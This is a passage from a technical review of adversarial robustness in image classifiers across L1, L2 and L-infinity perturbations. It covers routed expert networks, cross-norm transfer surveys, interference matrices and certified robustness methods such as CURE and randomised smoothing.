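Design made a large difference to how well L-infinity training carried over to L2 attacks. Before any fine-tuning, a convolutional network and the transformer DeiT-S, both from the same earlier study, had similar L-infinity accuracies of 36.7% and 35.6%. Under L2 attacks, which neither had trained on, the convolutional network's accuracy was 15.6% and DeiT-S's was 40.1%. Weak transfer from L-infinity to L2 therefore depends partly on the network or its training recipe, and not only on the two norm balls. The transformer had little advantage under L1 attacks, where its accuracy was 3.1% and the convolutional network's was zero.

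### More training images

If the joint networks do worse than the specialists because they have seen too few photographs, more data should narrow the gap.

Croce and Hein's results offer only an indirect test. Their WideResNet-28-10 specialist, trained on the standard 50,000 images, had 52.0% L-infinity accuracy, and the two published versions trained with extra images had 59.1% and 62.9%. Union accuracy rose much less, from 46.4% for E-AT from scratch to 48.7% and 50.1% after fine-tuning. However, the extra images had mostly gone into L-infinity training. Fine-tuning drew on a pool of 500,000 extra images, but its three epochs could use at most 150,000 of them, each about once. A clean test would train joint networks and specialists with the same design and recipe on datasets of increasing size, which none of these experiments did.

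There is also a theoretical result about sample size. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied when a network can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly and still do well on new ones. In their artificial data, each image consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal vector μ that depends on the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker may change every patch by up to τ. Under certain conditions, adversarial training produces a network with

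$$\text{robust test error}\le\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big)^2\Big),\qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma_p\sqrt d}.$$

Here *d* is the number of values in a patch, σ_p is the standard deviation of the noise, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and *C* is a constant. A stronger signal lowers the bound and a larger attack raises it. For example, if the bound without an attack is one error in 100 million, an attack half as long as the signal raises it to one in 100.

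The number of training images, *N*, affects the bound only through the condition that *N* × SNR² must exceed some constant, so halving the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) quadruples the number of images needed. For attacks close to the strength of the signal, the requirement is stricter, and the network's attention mechanism stops learning, which reduces the transformer to a linear model. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with their theory.

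The theorem supports the idea that enough data can make robust learning succeed, but it has little bearing on the gap to the specialists. It covers one norm at a time, and only L*p* norms with *p* of 2 or more, which excludes L1. It assumes the data contain a signal that the permitted attacks are too small to erase, and Tramèr and Boneh's exclusion proof rules out such a feature. The network has a single attention layer followed by a fixed linear one. The theorem also requires *d* to grow at least as fast as the square of *N*. For 50,000 images that square is 2.5 billion, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

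### What a router could gain

Designers can give each perturbation type its own weights instead of enlarging the network. A component called a router predicts from the input which type of attack produced it, then activates the weights for that type.

Suppose specialist *i* has a robust accuracy of *a*ᵢ against its own type, and an attacker using that type can trick the router on a share *m*ᵢ of the images. Then

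$$\text{accuracy of the routed network against type } i\;\ge\;a_i-m_i .$$

With a perfect router, the network matches each specialist on its own perturbation type, so average accuracy doesn't drop. In Croce and Hein's results, the 70-layer specialists reach 65.6% for L-infinity, 81.7% for L2 and 70.2% for L1, an average of 72.5%, while the fine-tuned joint network averages 63.6%. Routing between the specialists would therefore be sure to beat the joint network on average if attackers could trick the router on fewer than about 9% of images.

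A router can always recognise the perturbation type only if L-infinity and L1 changes never produce the same input, apart from changes small enough to fit both budgets. Those small changes do no harm, because both specialists should resist them. On Tramèr and Boneh's artificial distribution, larger changes of the two types do produce the same input, so no router could separate them. On photographs, recognising the type is sufficient for joint robustness but not necessary. If an L-infinity change to one horse and an L1 change to another produce the same picture, nobody can tell which attack was used, but "horse" is still the right answer.

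A router can easily distinguish rotations from L-infinity perturbations in the CIFAR-10 example that Tramèr and Boneh described, because rotating the photographs leaves black borders. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 4/255 can't turn the corners of a bright photograph black, so it can't make the photograph look rotated. The black corners of a rotated photograph are easy to detect unless the original already had dark edges.

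Perfect routing gives a weaker guarantee for union accuracy. With the two specialists in that example, union accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 71%, depending on how often they fail on the same images. The max scheme already reached 65.7%, so perfect routing might not improve on it.

The black borders also appear only because the attack fills empty space with black. If it filled the corners with neighbouring colours, the router would have to rely on a subtler clue, which the attacker might be able to fake.

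### Three designs with separate weights

Batch normalisation is a standard network layer that rescales each unit's outputs to a common mean and spread. In gated batch normalisation, published by Liu and colleagues in 2024, each perturbation type has its own copy of these layers, and a small gating network chooses between them. The network's main filters remain shared. When Xie and colleagues retrained this design on L*p* and colour attacks with a 34-layer network, its accuracy under L-infinity attack was 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on CIFAR-100. These results don't show whether the attack made the gate choose the wrong layers or the shared filters never became robust.

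Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, gave separate weights to a few whole layers. Their design is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input through one of several alternative versions of a layer. Training separate experts from scratch would be expensive, so they took them from a path between two trained networks. With θ₁ for the weights of an L1 specialist and θ₂ for those of an L-infinity specialist, the path is

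$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

Every value of *t* gives a complete network. Halfway along the path, the weights are a quarter θ₁, half ω and a quarter θ₂. Training adjusts only ω, to make networks all along the path resist L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-100, networks near each end were the most robust to attacks in that end's norm, while L2 robustness peaked in between.

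Zhang and Wang then considered only the networks on the path whose accuracy against their worst norm was within 2 points of the best. They picked four of these, one that did best on unaltered images and one that did best against each norm. They copied the three layers most sensitive to attack from each of the four, shared all other layers, and trained the experts and routers together.

| Dataset and network | MSD, union | One network from a path (ERMC), union | Robust CurveMoE, union |
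|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 15.21% | 15.86% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100, small vision transformer | 35.84% | 37.52% | 39.65% |

The routed network also had higher accuracy on unaltered images and against each norm separately. Increasing the number of layers with their own experts from three to five raised union accuracy further, to 19.45% and 42.93%, but increasing it to seven brought no additional improvement. Zhang and Wang don't list specialist accuracies alongside these scores, so the gap to the specialists is unknown. They also don't compare their design with an ordinary network that has as many weights. The improvement could come from extra capacity or longer training as well as from routing.

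### Routing by frequency

*TaFD*, by Xie and colleagues, uses the fact that different attacks leave different patterns in an image. L*p* attacks mostly add fine-grained noise, while colour attacks shift large areas together. The Fourier transform makes these patterns easier to distinguish by separating fine variations from coarse ones. During training, the method groups the known attacks by their frequency patterns, into six groups by default, and trains a small classifier to recognise the group. At five points in a 34-layer network, the predicted group determines which frequencies to emphasise and which of six sets of filters to use. All groups share the remaining layers.

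CIFAR-100 networks were tested against L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and five colour attacks. One of the colour attacks, ACE, recolours the whole image with an adjustable filter.

| Training or design | Clean images | L-infinity | L2 | ACE | Average over seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAMP* | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| Avg scheme | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
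| *TaFD* without recognising the group | 73.0% | 10.0% | 25.8% | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| *TaFD* without the frequency step | 75.0% | 15.1% | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.4% |
| *TaFD* | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

The average favours networks that resist colour attacks, because five of the seven attacks are of that kind. *TaFD* would still lead the avg scheme by about 7 points if L*p* and colour attacks counted equally. Routing without the frequency step provides more than half of *TaFD*'s advantage over the version that doesn't recognise the group.

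A perfect router with complete specialists would lose no accuracy, but against L-infinity attacks *TaFD* is 12 points below the L-infinity specialist, which *RAMP* matched at 25.5%. The shared layers may still carry a conflict, or the classifier may send some images to the wrong filters. Xie and colleagues don't report union accuracy, but it can't exceed 13.6% for *TaFD*, 7.3% for the avg scheme and 1.8% for *RAMP*, whose weakest result is against another colour attack.

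The comparison networks may have performed worse than they could have. On CIFAR-10, which is easier, the retrained *RAMP* network had only 3.3% L-infinity accuracy, while Jiang and Singh had reported about 46% for a smaller network. They designed *RAMP* for L*p* attacks, not for a mixture of seven attacks that includes colour changes. The method of Madaan and colleagues scored 1.7% under L-infinity attack with the 34-layer network but 40.1% with a small transformer hybrid. These large differences suggest that some training runs failed. On Tiny-ImageNet with the 34-layer network, *TaFD* also had lower average accuracy than that method, 12.2% compared with 14.1%.

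### Attacks on the router

An attacker who knows the design can try to fool the router as well as change the predicted label. Xie and colleagues found clear differences between attacks, but the attackers weren't trying to hide which type they were using. The results therefore don't show that the type stays recognisable when an attacker tries to hide it.

They tested this by giving each attack a second goal of making the group classifier give any wrong answer, weighted by a factor λ. With larger values of λ, the group classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero under the L-infinity attack and one colour attack. The network's robust accuracy didn't fall for any of the seven attacks, and for some it rose. Their explanation is that an attack loses strength when it has to imitate another type's frequency pattern, and that the two goals pull the search in different directions.

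That explanation is plausible, but the test is weak. If a combined attack does worse than the plain one, the attacker can keep the plain one. A stronger attacker would try every value of λ on each image and succeed if any worked. It would also pick the set of filters that is weakest for that image and steer the router there, instead of accepting any wrong group. The choice of filters is a hard switch with no useful gradient, so the attacks used a smooth approximation. Xie and colleagues ran only gradient-based L-infinity and L2 attacks, and a strong gradient-free attack would be a better check for gradient masking.

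Zhang and Wang's attack used L-infinity perturbations that pushed the router towards the L1 expert and made that expert give a wrong label. They repeated the test with looser limits on how far an expert's worst-norm accuracy could fall below the best on the path.

| Dataset | Limit on experts | L-infinity accuracy, standard attacks | Accuracy under the attack on router and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
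| CIFAR-100 | 2 points | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 points | 21.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 points | 22.3% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 points | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 points | 42.9% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 points | 47.5% | 15.7% |

Looser limits let the experts specialise more, which improves the standard scores but makes the network much easier to attack through its router. On ImageNet-100, relaxing the limit from 2 to 10 points raised standard L-infinity accuracy by 5.5 points but lowered accuracy under the router attack by 22.5 points. The strict limit protects the network by keeping the experts similar, which also reduces what routing can contribute.

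The router attack also casts doubt on the CIFAR-100 result. Zhang and Wang don't restate the attack's budget or specify whether the accuracy is that of the whole network or only the targeted expert. If it is the whole network's accuracy at the usual budget, true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, below the 15.2% reported for MSD. The MSD network has no router to attack, although other attacks might lower its score too. On ImageNet-100, the routed network would stay ahead, with at most 38.2% against 37.5% for the best alternative.

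Neither paper tests an attacker who combines perturbation types on one image. Such attacks are a particular danger for routed networks. If a photograph is both rotated and noisy, the black borders left by the rotation cause the network to route it to the rotation specialist, which was not trained to resist noise. In Rowe and colleagues' tests, the rotation specialist's accuracy fell to zero when the attacker added L-infinity noise.

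## Surveys across many models and attacks

In a survey, researchers collect networks that other teams have already trained, run many attacks on each one, and look for patterns in the results. This shows how common trade-offs are among existing networks but can't establish their cause, because the networks also differ in size, training data, training recipe and age. Researchers can control such differences in a training experiment.

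### Average and worst-case results

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) compared average and worst-case robustness in *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark that tested 16 networks against 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). According to Talluri's (2026) summary in *AUTO-ART*, a literature review combined with a testing toolkit, average robustness had improved, but the networks did worse than random guessing under the worst attack.

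That result doesn't show that the attack types exclude each other, because the hardest type at its greatest strength can determine the worst case by itself and might defeat even a specialist. *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), another version of their paper on bandit selection, compares their networks with others on this benchmark by average score. That doesn't settle the matter either, because an average doesn't show whether the worst case improved.

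Talluri also tested ten public CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity training and reports a gap of 23.5 points, but defines it in two ways. In the abstract, the 23.5 points are the difference between average and worst-case robustness. In the results, they are the drop from L-infinity accuracy to accuracy in the worst norm, and the difference between average and worst-case robustness is 11.2 points.

The L1 tests behind Talluri's figure used a single attack, EAD, with budgets of at most 10. Scionis and colleagues tested six L-infinity specialists from five of the same teams, using stronger attacks and an L1 budget of 12. Those networks were 47 to 59 points less accurate under L1 attack than under L-infinity attack. In both surveys, L1 is the weak point of L-infinity specialists, but Talluri's figure is not a reliable estimate of how weak they are.

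### Rankings that change with the norm

Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks separately under four norms. The additional one, L0, counts how many values in the image have changed, regardless of the size of the changes. Each network's score is

$$\text{score}(f)=\frac{\int\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int\rho^*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon},$$

where ρ*_f*(ε) is the network's robust accuracy at budget ε. The curve ρ* belongs to an imaginary network that, on each image, is as robust as the best of the 20. A score of 100% would mean that one network was the most robust on every image.

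| Network | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint network by Maini and colleagues | 2nd (64.6%) | 3rd (60.0%) | 7th (60.4%) | 15th (45.6%) |
| L1 specialist | 3rd (63.4%) | 1st (81.9%) | 3rd (73.9%) | 16th (43.3%) |
| L2 specialist, 18 layers | 5th (50.1%) | 2nd (64.1%) | 1st (82.0%) | 12th (54.5%) |
| L-infinity specialist, 18 layers | 19th (23.5%) | 16th (24.2%) | 13th (56.4%) | 9th (70.7%) |
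| Leading L-infinity specialist | 13th (36.0%) | 14th (25.5%) | 16th (54.2%) | 1st (87.7%) |

The joint network was trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, but it ranks near the top only under L0 and L1. Under L-infinity, it ranks behind eleven L-infinity specialists and three L2 specialists. Joint training may not be the cause of this low rank, because the network dates from 2019 and many of its competitors come from later work with better training methods.

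The 18-layer L2 specialist shows how much the recipe can matter. Although it was trained only on L2 attacks, it is more robust in all three norms than the joint network, which was trained on all three. At the usual budgets, its accuracy is 43.1% for L1, 77.1% for L2 and 44.0% for L-infinity, compared with 40.3%, 58.9% and 35.5% for the joint network.

The two 18-layer specialists come from the same team, so comparing them is fairer than most comparisons in the survey. The L2 specialist is 13 points less accurate than the L-infinity specialist under L-infinity attack, but 12 points more accurate under L2 attack and 39 points more accurate under L1 attack. One likely reason is that L2 training includes large changes to a few values. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the usual L-infinity limit.

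Kang and colleagues' 2019 scores on ImageNet classes also suggest that robustness transfers better from L2 to L-infinity than the other way. The network they trained against the strongest L2 attacks scored within about 9 points of the best L-infinity-trained network on L-infinity attacks, while every L-infinity-trained network scored at least 14 points below that L2-trained network on L2 attacks.

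### How the choice of networks creates a pattern

Three of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks score below 20% under both L1 and L-infinity attacks. For the other 17, the rank correlation between L1 and L-infinity scores is −0.65, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order), so networks that resist L-infinity attacks better tend to resist L1 attacks worse.

This negative correlation comes almost entirely from comparing networks with different training. The eleven networks most robust to L-infinity attacks all had L-infinity training, while the six most robust to L1 attacks are the L1 specialist, the joint network and four L2 specialists. Among the eleven L-infinity specialists alone, the correlation is 0.10, which is consistent with no relationship given so few networks. Improving an L-infinity specialist doesn't seem to make it worse against L1 attacks.

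All ten ImageNet networks in the survey were trained against L-infinity attacks, and their L1 and L-infinity robustness rankings correlate at 0.85. Three networks from one team are in the top four under every norm. These ten networks alone would suggest that the two kinds of robustness increase together, whereas the CIFAR-10 survey suggests that they conflict.

Networks with the same training norm and similar L-infinity robustness can still differ greatly in their robustness to attacks in other norms. Two of the ImageNet networks, both trained on L-infinity attacks, have accuracies of 45.2% and 46.0% under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255. Under L1 attacks with a budget of 40, the first has 8.1% accuracy and the second has 36.0%.

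### What the interference matrix measures

Training one network on different attacks removes many of the differences between networks that complicate surveys. Wang and colleagues did this in their bandit study by training an L-infinity specialist for three epochs on each attack. Their later experiments use 21 attacks, but the matrix of changes in robust accuracy covers only 11.

The table shows part of the matrix, in percentage points. The wood attack adds a pattern like wood grain, and the Gabor attack adds a striped texture.

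| Trained on | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Wood | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | +5.8 | +7.7 | +4.1 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| L2 | −10.5 | +4.1 | +14.2 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| L1 | +3.7 | +8.5 | +19.2 | +9.1 | +8.9 |
| Wood | −21.2 | −29.8 | −30.1 | +9.7 | −3.3 |
| Snow | −1.1 | −3.3 | +1.0 | −1.8 | +4.0 |
| Gabor | +26.1 | +21.0 | +14.3 | −16.6 | −13.2 |

Robustness transfers very unevenly between perturbation types. Training against L-infinity attacks raised accuracy under L2 attacks by 7.7 points, while L2 training lowered accuracy under L-infinity attacks by 10.5 points. L-infinity training also helped against the wood attack, while wood training lowered L-infinity accuracy by 21 points.

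Mutual exclusion is symmetric, so it can't explain this pattern. Some pairs even helped each other. L-infinity training raised L1 accuracy by 4.1 points, and L1 training raised L-infinity accuracy by 3.7, even though Tramèr and Boneh proved exclusion for these norms on their artificial distribution. Evidently the network could still improve against one attack without getting worse against the other.

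Part of the asymmetry probably comes from the order of training. Wood training lowered L1 accuracy by 30.1 points, but an L-infinity specialist has little L1 accuracy to lose (Croce and Hein's 18-layer specialist had only 7.7%). The network must have gained L1 robustness before the wood training, presumably during the L2 and L1 training listed above it. Wang and colleagues also describe the fine-tuning as sequential, so each row appears to show the change from the previous stage rather than from the original network.

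This would also explain the 26-point gain in L-infinity accuracy from Gabor training. The network had lost much of its original robustness by then, so it was probably recovering some of it. Restarting from the same network for every attack, or repeating the sequence in different orders, would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the attacks themselves.

The order also changes the meaning of the matrix's total. The 121 entries add up to −1.578, or −158 percentage points. If the rows are successive stages, this total is the net change from start to finish, an average loss of 14 points per attack. The other version of the paper gives −0.355, which is the sum for the first seven attacks only, an average loss of 5 points per attack.

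### Forgetting and the remaining trade-off

Wang and colleagues attribute the net loss to parameter drift, in which training on a new attack moves the weights away from values that worked for earlier ones. For two attacks, they show that a small training step on the second attack doesn't raise the average loss across both if

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

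Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and ∇*R*_avg is the gradient of the average worst-case loss. The angle ψ is between that gradient and the gradient for the new attack, and λ_max measures how sharply the average loss curves. The limit on a safe step is highest when the two gradients point in the same direction, half as high when they are 60 degrees apart, and zero at 90 degrees.

This condition describes how a network forgets, but it doesn't establish that the attacks conflict, because a training step can be too large even when other weights would make the network robust to both.

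Their later experiments support the forgetting explanation. The starting network averaged 31.1% accuracy against the three L*p* attacks and 35.9% against 18 others. When training cycled through all 21 attacks in a fixed order, those averages rose to 54.0% and 48.5%. Training on many attacks therefore does not always cause the net loss seen in the matrix.

A smaller trade-off remained even with mixed training. Wang and colleagues varied the weight of each L*p* attack in their bandit method and kept the weights of the other 18 attacks at 1.

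| Weight of each L*p* attack | Average L*p* accuracy | Average accuracy against the other 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 52.9% | 50.7% |
| 12 | 53.2% | 49.2% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 3 gained 2.2 points against L*p* attacks and lost about half a point against the others. Raising it from 3 to 12 gained another 0.6 points against L*p* attacks and lost 3.3 against the others. The loss for each point gained was thus much larger when the network was already more robust to L*p* attacks. Because these are averages, they don't show whether union accuracy followed the same pattern.

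Training on more attacks had a similar effect. As Wang and colleagues added more of the 18 other attacks, average robustness across all attacks rose, while L*p* robustness declined slightly but steadily.

### A parallel with fog and contrast

Trade-offs also occur among image corruptions such as random noise, fog and low contrast, which no attacker has chosen to fool the network. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) reports that training with random noise or with adversarial attacks improved accuracy under noise but reduced it under fog and contrast changes.

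They explained the difference by spatial frequency, the distinction between coarse and fine variations that *TaFD* also uses to choose its filters. Random noise is, on average, equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs are weak at high frequencies, so the noise obscures mostly fine detail.

Lowering the contrast has a different effect. If *m* is an image's average brightness and *c* is a number between 0 and 1, the change is

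$$x'-x=(c-1)(x-m).$$

Lowering a photograph's contrast produces a change with the same mix of frequencies as the photograph, apart from its average brightness, so most of the change is at low frequencies. Fog also changes broad areas. A network that learns to ignore fine detail has to rely more on coarse structure, which fog and low contrast disturb.

Under this explanation, a trade-off is likely but not inevitable when training covers only one part of the frequency range. Yin and colleagues suggested reducing it by training on a more varied set of image changes.

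Frequency alone doesn't explain the results with stronger, targeted attacks. In Wang and colleagues' matrix, L-infinity and L1 training raised accuracy against a fog attack by 6.3 and 12.3 points, while L2 training lowered it by 8.5. These changes aren't directly comparable with Yin's, because the network already had L-infinity training and the fog attack searched for the most damaging pattern. But they show that L*p* training doesn't always make a network more vulnerable to fog.

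## Evidence from certified robustness

When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust or the attack may be weak. A certificate removes this doubt because it is a mathematical proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the classifier's prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

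Certified robustness can understate a network's true robustness, because a proof can fail on an image that is safe. Exact checking is too slow for large networks, so most methods approximate. Interval bound propagation, for example, tracks each unit's lowest and highest possible values. Suppose two pixel values each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes their sum (0.8 to 1.2), another computes their difference (−0.2 to 0.2), and a later unit adds the two results. The second pixel cancels out, so the true range is 0.8 to 1.2, but the method treats the two units as independent and gives 0.6 to 1.4. If the prediction changes only when the later unit's value falls below 0.7, the network is robust here, but the method can't prove it.

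In Croce and Hein's tests, a CIFAR-10 network with joint adversarial training kept 42.9% accuracy under attack, but the proof methods couldn't certify its robustness on any image.

### Guarantees for every norm at once

Croce and Hein therefore trained networks to be easy to certify. Their method, MMR-Universal, uses the linear regions of ReLU networks. Inside a region, the L*p* distance from an image *x* to a flat boundary has an exact formula:

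$$d_p(x)=\frac{|v^\top x+a|}{\|v\|_q},$$

where *v* and *a* define the boundary and L*q* is the dual of L*p*. Two kinds of boundary matter. At a decision boundary the predicted label changes, and at a region boundary the network switches to another linear classifier. If the nearest decision boundary is at a distance of 2 and the nearest region boundary at 3, the smallest change that alters the prediction has size exactly 2. If the distances are the other way round, the guarantee still reaches only 2, because a different classifier applies beyond that point.

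Training adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − *d*/γ) for each nearby boundary, where *d* is the distance to the boundary and γ is a target distance. The penalty is 0.5 for a boundary at half the target distance and zero for one beyond the target. The method applies this penalty only in L1 and L-infinity. Within one linear region the convex-hull argument holds exactly, so the two guarantees extend to L2 and all other norms in between.

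| Dataset | L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets | Error on unaltered images | Union error found by attacks | Certified limit on union error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 3.0% | 12.4% | 20.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 18.6% | 43.5% | 52.9% |
| German traffic signs | 4/255, 0.2, 3 | 16.0% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.1, 2 | 47.0% | 63.8% | 64.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the network's true union accuracy on the 1,000 tested images is between 35.4% and 36.2%, a far more precise result than any from attacks alone. The best certified union accuracy among the other networks compared was 2.0%.

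The guarantees come with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The network misclassifies 47% of those in CIFAR-10, compared with 35% for the one with joint adversarial training. The perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10 are also a quarter, a fifth and a sixth of the usual ones. In 2022, Croce and Hein themselves wrote that the approach works only for small networks and relatively small budgets.

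### Training on certified bounds

Jiang and colleagues developed CURE, a family of training methods for larger budgets. They call it the first deterministic framework for certified robustness in several norms, although MMR-Universal came earlier. For each image, CURE searches for a damaging change under L-infinity and under L2, puts a small box around each altered image, and uses interval bounds to limit the loss anywhere in the box. The simplest versions then combine the two losses much as the avg, max and random-sampling schemes do in adversarial training.

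The full version also uses updates from ordinary training and pairing across norms, two ideas from *RAMP*. Here, the pairing aligns certified bounds instead of predictions, on images for which the network is already certified robust in one norm. Another version uses the same method to fine-tune a network trained specifically for L-infinity robustness.

The networks have seven layers. None was trained on L1 perturbations, but the tests cover all three norms. Every row below uses the L-infinity specialist as the benchmark because it has the lowest certified accuracy of the specialists. The joint result is the best result among the CURE versions.

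| Dataset | L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets | L-infinity specialist, own norm | L-infinity specialist, union | Joint network, union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 97.0% | 94.9% | 97.5% | −0.5 points |
| MNIST | 0.3, 1, 2 | 92.1% | 38.5% | 70.5% | 21.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 60.3% | 60.3% | 61.2% | −0.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 1 | 36.3% | 3.5% | 29.3% | 7.0 points |
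| CIFAR-100 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 26.4% | 14.8% | 30.4% | −4.0 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255, 0.14, 0.28 | 19.4% | 12.9% | 23.5% | −4.1 points |

At the smaller budgets, the joint networks match or beat the specialists. Where the gap is negative, the joint network did better, so the specialist was not the best possible. The Tiny-ImageNet result is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues certified only 170 images and the gap is seven images. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller budgets, L-infinity training alone was almost as good as joint training, so that setting is a weak test for conflict between perturbation types.

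The gap becomes positive at the larger budgets. This could mean that the conflict grows with the budget, but the proofs probably also become looser. The CIFAR-10 L-infinity specialist has a certified accuracy of 6.0% against L2 changes of 0.5, whereas Croce and Hein's 18-layer L-infinity specialist kept about 60% accuracy under L2 attacks of that size. The two networks differ, but loose bounds probably explain much of the difference in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their L2 training uses a box in place of an L2 ball, which makes the bounds less precise.

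Certified union accuracy also depends on the training method. With the same network design and images, training on the larger of the two losses gave 16.8% at the larger CIFAR-10 budgets. Aligning the bounds raised this to 23.6%, and adding the updates from ordinary training raised it to 26.3%.

Joint training also improved guarantees against small rotations, shears and changes in scale or brightness. On CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy against three sets of these changes was 28.1% for the L-infinity specialist and 34.9% for the best joint network. On MNIST the improvement was only 0.6 points. Networks trained for geometric guarantees did poorly against norm-bounded perturbations, with a certified union accuracy of at most 21.5% at the smaller CIFAR-10 budgets, compared with 61.2% for CURE. However, the paper gives identical L1 and L2 accuracies for three differently trained geometric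 networks, so some of those figures may be wrong.

### Splitting the loss between two norms

Jiang and colleagues motivate CURE with their split of the union error. If *r* is the norm in which the network has the higher error, then

$$R_{\text{union}}(f)=R_r(f)+R_{\text{align}}(f),$$

where *R*_align is the alignment error, from images that only the other norm defeats. (Their formula for it requires only that *some* change in norm *r* leaves the prediction correct. The equation needs this to hold for *every* such change, as their description in words says.) Subtracting the lowest error that any classifier can achieve against *r* gives

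$$R_{\text{union}}(f)-R_r^*=\big(R_r(f)-R_r^*\big)+R_{\text{align}}(f).$$

If *r* is also the harder norm for the best specialists, the left side is the gap to the best possible specialist. The network can lose accuracy because it is less robust in the harder norm than it could be, or because it fails on additional images under the other norm.

At the larger CIFAR-10 budgets, L2 was the weakest norm for both joint networks. CURE's two additions to the training raised certified L2 accuracy from 19.5% to 28.1%, while the share of images that failed certification only in other norms fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Most of the 9.5-point improvement in certified accuracy across all norms together therefore came from better L2 robustness, although the alignment technique was designed to reduce the share that failed only in other norms.

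Their Theorem 4.2 then replaces the first part with a term based on the network's loss on unaltered images. This step fails because a low loss on unaltered images doesn't limit the error under attack. On the artificial distribution with one strong and many weak features, the best classifier for unaltered inputs makes the new term zero, yet its error under the L-infinity attack is 85.9%, compared with 2.3% for a specialist. The exact split still holds, but the theorem doesn't explain why two norms conflict.

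### Randomised smoothing and the shape of the noise

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on each copy, and returns the label with the most votes. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if the winning label gets a share ρ of the votes, no L2 change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(ρ) can change the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so a 90% share gives a radius of 1.28σ. The vote is a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a failure probability of 0.1%.

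They also found that, for images whose predicted class only just wins the vote, the best noise depends on the norm. The best noise against L1 changes is cube-shaped, such as noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range for each pixel. The best noise against L2 changes is spherical, such as Gaussian noise. For L-infinity changes, the ideal shape is too complicated to sample from, but a sphere comes close.

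The table applies their formulas to an image with 3,072 values, assuming a 90% share of the votes. Both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 0.58 per value.

| Noise | Certified L1 radius | Certified L2 radius | Certified L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.74 | 0.74 | 3.4/255 |
| Even between −1 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.08/255 |

Shifting a cube along one axis moves only a thin slice of it outside its old position, but shifting it slightly along all 3,072 axes moves out a slice for each axis, and the slices add up. Cube-shaped noise is therefore slightly better for L1 here but about 40 times worse for the other two norms. Its L1 advantage was larger in practice. On CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 1.5, Yang and colleagues certified 51% of test images with this noise, compared with 24% for the previous best method.

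### Why certified L-infinity radii shrink

A Gaussian certificate covers the largest L-infinity ball that fits inside its L2 ball, so the L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by √*d*. Certifying the usual radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the votes would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.36 on pixel values that range from 0 to 1, which would hide almost all of the image from the base classifier.

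Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that other noise can't avoid this growth. If an allowed change moves the noise cloud so far that it hardly overlaps with its old position, some base classifier can give the two clouds different labels, which breaks the guarantee. A guarantee for every base classifier therefore requires noise that looks nearly the same after every allowed shift. Changing all *d* values by ε is a shift of L2 length ε√*d*, and allowed shifts of roughly this length exist in at least *d*/2 perpendicular directions. The noise has to be wide in all of them, so its variance must grow in proportion to *d*ε² for nearly every pixel.

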